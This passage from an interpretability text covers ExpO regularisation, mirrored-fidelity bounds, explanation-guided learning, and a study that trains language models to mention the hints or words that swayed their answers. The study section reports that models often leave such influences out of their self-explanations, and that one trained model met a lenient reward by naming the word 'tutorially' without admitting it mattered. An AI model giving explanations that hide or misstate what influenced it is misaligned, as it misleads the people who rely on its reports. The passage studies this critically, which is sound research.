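The two methods at the bottom use masking, as the score does, and the search optimises the score itself, so their lead on film reviews is unsurprising. The top row is more informative because it shows that gradient times input did worse than random masking on film reviews, even though the model had learned to handle masked words. Masked fine-tuning therefore makes the test valid but does not make every explanation faithful. The experiment also cannot show how much masked fine-tuning improves explanations, because the score would be invalid for a model trained without it.

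Masked fine-tuning can also change what the model relies on. In the two-input example, suppose that training includes copies of (1, 1) with x1 or x2 masked, still with the correct output of 4. The model 4·x1 would then make errors when x1 is masked, because it ignores x2. A model that fits these copies outputs 4 when either input is masked and 2, the average in the training data, when both are. The removal test correctly shows that this model can use either input. But (1, 0), where neither input is masked and the two disagree, is still outside the training data.

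The method lets users check the fidelity of a single explanation of the model they are using. This check is valid for familiar kinds of text with words missing. It does not guarantee that any explanation will pass, that different explanation methods will agree, or that the result will hold for texts from a new source.

### Adding the surrogate's error to the training loss

Masking suits explanations that rank words, while a surrogate such as LIME's needs a model that is close to linear around each input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced ExpO (explanation-based optimization), which adds a penalty for departures from linearity. Training minimises

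(1/N)·Σ [ L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ·R(f, xᵢ) ],

where N is the number of training examples, L is the prediction error, γ sets the weight of the penalty, and R is the error of a local linear surrogate. The program fits this surrogate to the model's outputs at random points around the training example xᵢ, much as LIME does, and averages the squared gaps.

Suppose that f(x) = x² and the points around x = 3 are 2, 3 and 4. The outputs are 4, 9 and 16, and the best line is 6x − 8.33. Its errors are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, so the penalty, which is the mean of their squares, is 0.22. A straight-line model has a penalty of zero however steep it is, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network cannot have a slope steeper than 1. Plumb and colleagues found that common penalties on the size of a network's weights did not make models easier to explain.

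They trained neural networks on seven regression tasks and measured LIME's error around inputs that were not in the training data. They rescaled all variables to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Prediction error, ordinary training | Prediction error, ExpO | LIME's error, ordinary training | LIME's error, ExpO |
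|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Quality of red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |

Explanations from MAPLE, another local linear method, mostly improved too, so the gain was not specific to LIME. Plumb and colleagues report that the smallest improvements were around 25%, though a few of their results are closer to 20%. Explanations also became more consistent across similar inputs. On the song data, the average squared change in LIME's explanation between neighbouring points fell from 0.0368 to 0.0017.

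A user study suggests that the improvement matters in practice. Participants saw explanations of a house-price model and changed one feature at a time until the predicted price reached a target. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. With the ordinary model, a change that should have raised the price sometimes lowered it.

These gains are averages. LIME's average error of 0.057 for house prices could mean an error of 0.57 for one house in ten and none for the others. The evidence also covers only small neighbourhoods around inputs from the same source as the training data.

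### ExpO and self-explaining networks

Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on a breast cancer dataset. They explained all the models with LIME and MAPLE and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | LIME's error | MAPLE's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | 99% | 0.1 | 0.039 |
| ExpO, with a heavier penalty | 92% | 0.0035 | 0.0014 |
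| Self-explaining network | 92% | 0.013 | 0.014 |

ExpO could therefore produce either a more accurate model or an equally accurate one that was easier to approximate. But the comparison puts the self-explaining network at a disadvantage by replacing its own explanations with those of LIME and MAPLE. With its own explanations, the network's error was 0.000031, about a hundredth of LIME's error for the heavily penalised ExpO model. Those explanations were less stable, however, with an average squared change of 0.0021 compared with 0.000024. These results look more like a trade-off than "generally comparable", as Plumb and colleagues call them, because the intrinsic explanation had higher fidelity but was less consistent across similar inputs than the extrinsic one. The comparison used one small dataset, which is not enough to show whether this holds generally.

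### A bound based on mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

ExpO's gains carried over to unseen examples in the experiments, and a shorter early version of the paper, by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), also offers a theoretical justification for expecting this. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) goes further and connects the quality of local explanations to the accuracy of a model's predictions. It does so with a new measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Let x be an input from the real data, x′ a random neighbour, and g with a subscript the surrogate made at that point. The usual measure and the mirrored one are

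neighbourhood fidelity = E[ ( g_x(x′) − f(x′) )² ],

mirrored neighbourhood fidelity = E[ ( g_x′(x) − f(x) )² ].

The usual measure tests the explanation of a real input on invented neighbours of that input. The mirrored measure generates explanations at the neighbours and tests them on the real input. Lower values are better for both. Nagarajan and Li (2021), who co-wrote the paper, argue in an article of the same title that the mirrored measure is less sensitive to a model's erratic behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

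This advantage comes with a drawback in the two-input example. If one uses explanation A, B or C as the surrogate at every point, each has a mirrored error of zero, because the test compares outputs only at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The usual measure can show that B and C are false if the neighbours include (1, 0).

The bound on a model's squared error on new data has the following form, apart from constants:

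test error ≤ training error + mirrored neighbourhood fidelity + ρ·R(G).

R(G) is the Rademacher complexity of the class of surrogates. It is small for linear functions and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m training examples. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all identical and can reach √m if none overlap. With 10,000 examples, 1/√m is 0.01 and ρ lies between 1 and 100. A ρ of 100 cancels the benefit of more data and makes the bound uninformative. In experiments with neural networks, Nagarajan and Li found neighbourhoods wide enough to keep ρ near m^0.2, which is about 6 for 10,000 examples, without making the surrogates too inaccurate.

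The bound therefore supports the intuition that a model which simple surrogates can imitate over wide areas should also predict well on new data. But it assumes the explanations are faithful and guarantees only the accuracy of the predictions. A companion bound covers the explanations produced by methods such as MAPLE, which fit their surrogates to a fixed dataset. It limits the mirrored error on new data to the mirrored error on the training data plus a similar complexity term. This guarantee applies to the average over inputs from the same distribution, not to any single explanation. With many features, both bounds become too large to be useful.

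The average error over one neighbourhood can support a somewhat narrower guarantee. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) considers linear explanations that use only a few features and match the model exactly at x. When such an explanation gives a neighbour the same output as x, the model's output for that neighbour should also be close to f(x). If these neighbours make up a share p of the neighbourhood, the average squared difference between their model outputs and f(x) is at most the explanation's overall error (its average squared error over the neighbourhood) divided by p. For example, an overall error of 0.01 and a share of 0.2 give a limit of 0.05. An explanation can also be accurate for these neighbours and wrong about the rest, so minimising the overall error may overlook some good explanations.

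### Rewarding language models for naming what influenced them

The error of a language model's written explanation is harder to measure during training than a surrogate's. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) built a reward from the model's own behaviour. They added a random word to a question, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", where A is wrong. They counted the addition as influential if the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer, and it received a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned an influential addition or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

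Half the additions in the data were influential, so a model could not do well by mentioning every addition or none. The measure of success is the correlation between whether an addition was influential and whether the model mentioned it. For example, a model that mentions 80% of influential additions and 20% of the others scores 0.6.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, on two datasets. They tested both models on held-out questions from those datasets and on two datasets of other kinds. The table shows scores before and after training on the same type of addition.

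| Model and type of addition | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The 0.691 highlighted in the paper's summary is by far the best of the four results on new datasets. With random words, both models still scored below 0.1 on new datasets, and Qwen's small gain was well within the margin of error. Training on one type of addition also helped little with the other. The paper's text says that training Llama on random words raised its score on hints to 0.178, but the detailed results give 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for a model trained on hints and tested on random words.

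There are also reasons for caution about the gains on familiar datasets. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled each addition as influential or not, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers shifting towards the old labels, and they did not measure whether its answers became less accurate.

The reward is also lenient, because it only requires that the added word appear in the explanation. In one example, inserting "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. The trained model's explanation was that someone giving directions would not worry about organising them in a "tutorially" fashion. This counted as a faithful mention, although nothing in it indicated that the word had affected the answer.

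On average, the method improves one aspect of fidelity, which is whether a model mentions an influence of a type it has trained on. On new data, the improvement was reliable only for hints. A high score also does not show that the rest of the explanation is true.

### Training explanations to match human expectations

ExpO and the reward for self-explanations both compare an explanation with what the model does. Explanation-guided learning compares it with what people think the model should do. Training minimises

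prediction error + λ·(gap between the model's explanation and the human one),

where the human explanation might be an outline of the lung on an X-ray, and λ sets how much the gap counts. The hope is that a model whose explanations point to the right evidence will also come to use that evidence.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this hope in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that depended on the type of garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the training data, the shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of pictures. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and the garment's outline served as the human explanation.

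They compared four additions to the training loss. "Invariance" penalises gradients outside the outline, and "alignment" pushes the gradient map to match it. Both leave the pictures unchanged. "Sufficiency" also trains the network on pictures that show only the garment, and "uncertainty" discourages confident predictions when the garment is missing. For each addition, they chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on test pictures with random shortcuts, then checked whether the explanations had improved too.

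Changing the pictures improved predictions but not the look of the explanations. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, mainly through sufficiency and mainly when the shortcut was a square or a background. It helped less with a colour cast, which also covers the garment and so remains when the background is cut out. Constraining the gradients raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but it increased the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 points.

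A constraint on gradients can improve an explanation's appearance without changing what the model relies on. Suppose a model's infection score is 4 when the brightness of a hospital's marker is above 0.5, and 0 when it is below. The gradient is zero at a brightness of exactly 0 or 1, so a penalty on gradients outside the lung has no effect on the model's use of the marker. Yet removing a marker of brightness 1 lowers the score by 4. In the experiments, plausibility also improved most clearly for gradient-based explanations, with weaker gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

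Fidelity did not reliably improve with either accuracy or plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering features in the order of their attributions. When the background matched the garment in 95% of training pictures, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the garment, but the fidelity of all six explanation methods fell. Invariance and alignment raised the fidelity of gradient-based explanations in some cases, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. Explanation-guided learning therefore guarantees none of the three criteria. Its clearest benefit is that predictions become more robust on average, though the effect depends on the type of shortcut.

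Explanations can become less faithful even as the model improves. When a coloured square matched the garment in 95% of training pictures, the ordinary ResNet18 relied heavily on the square, and its explanations could score well on fidelity by pointing to it. Training with all four additions made the network rely more on the garment and the explanations point more to it, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the garment more than the network had, since the network was still somewhat sensitive to the square.
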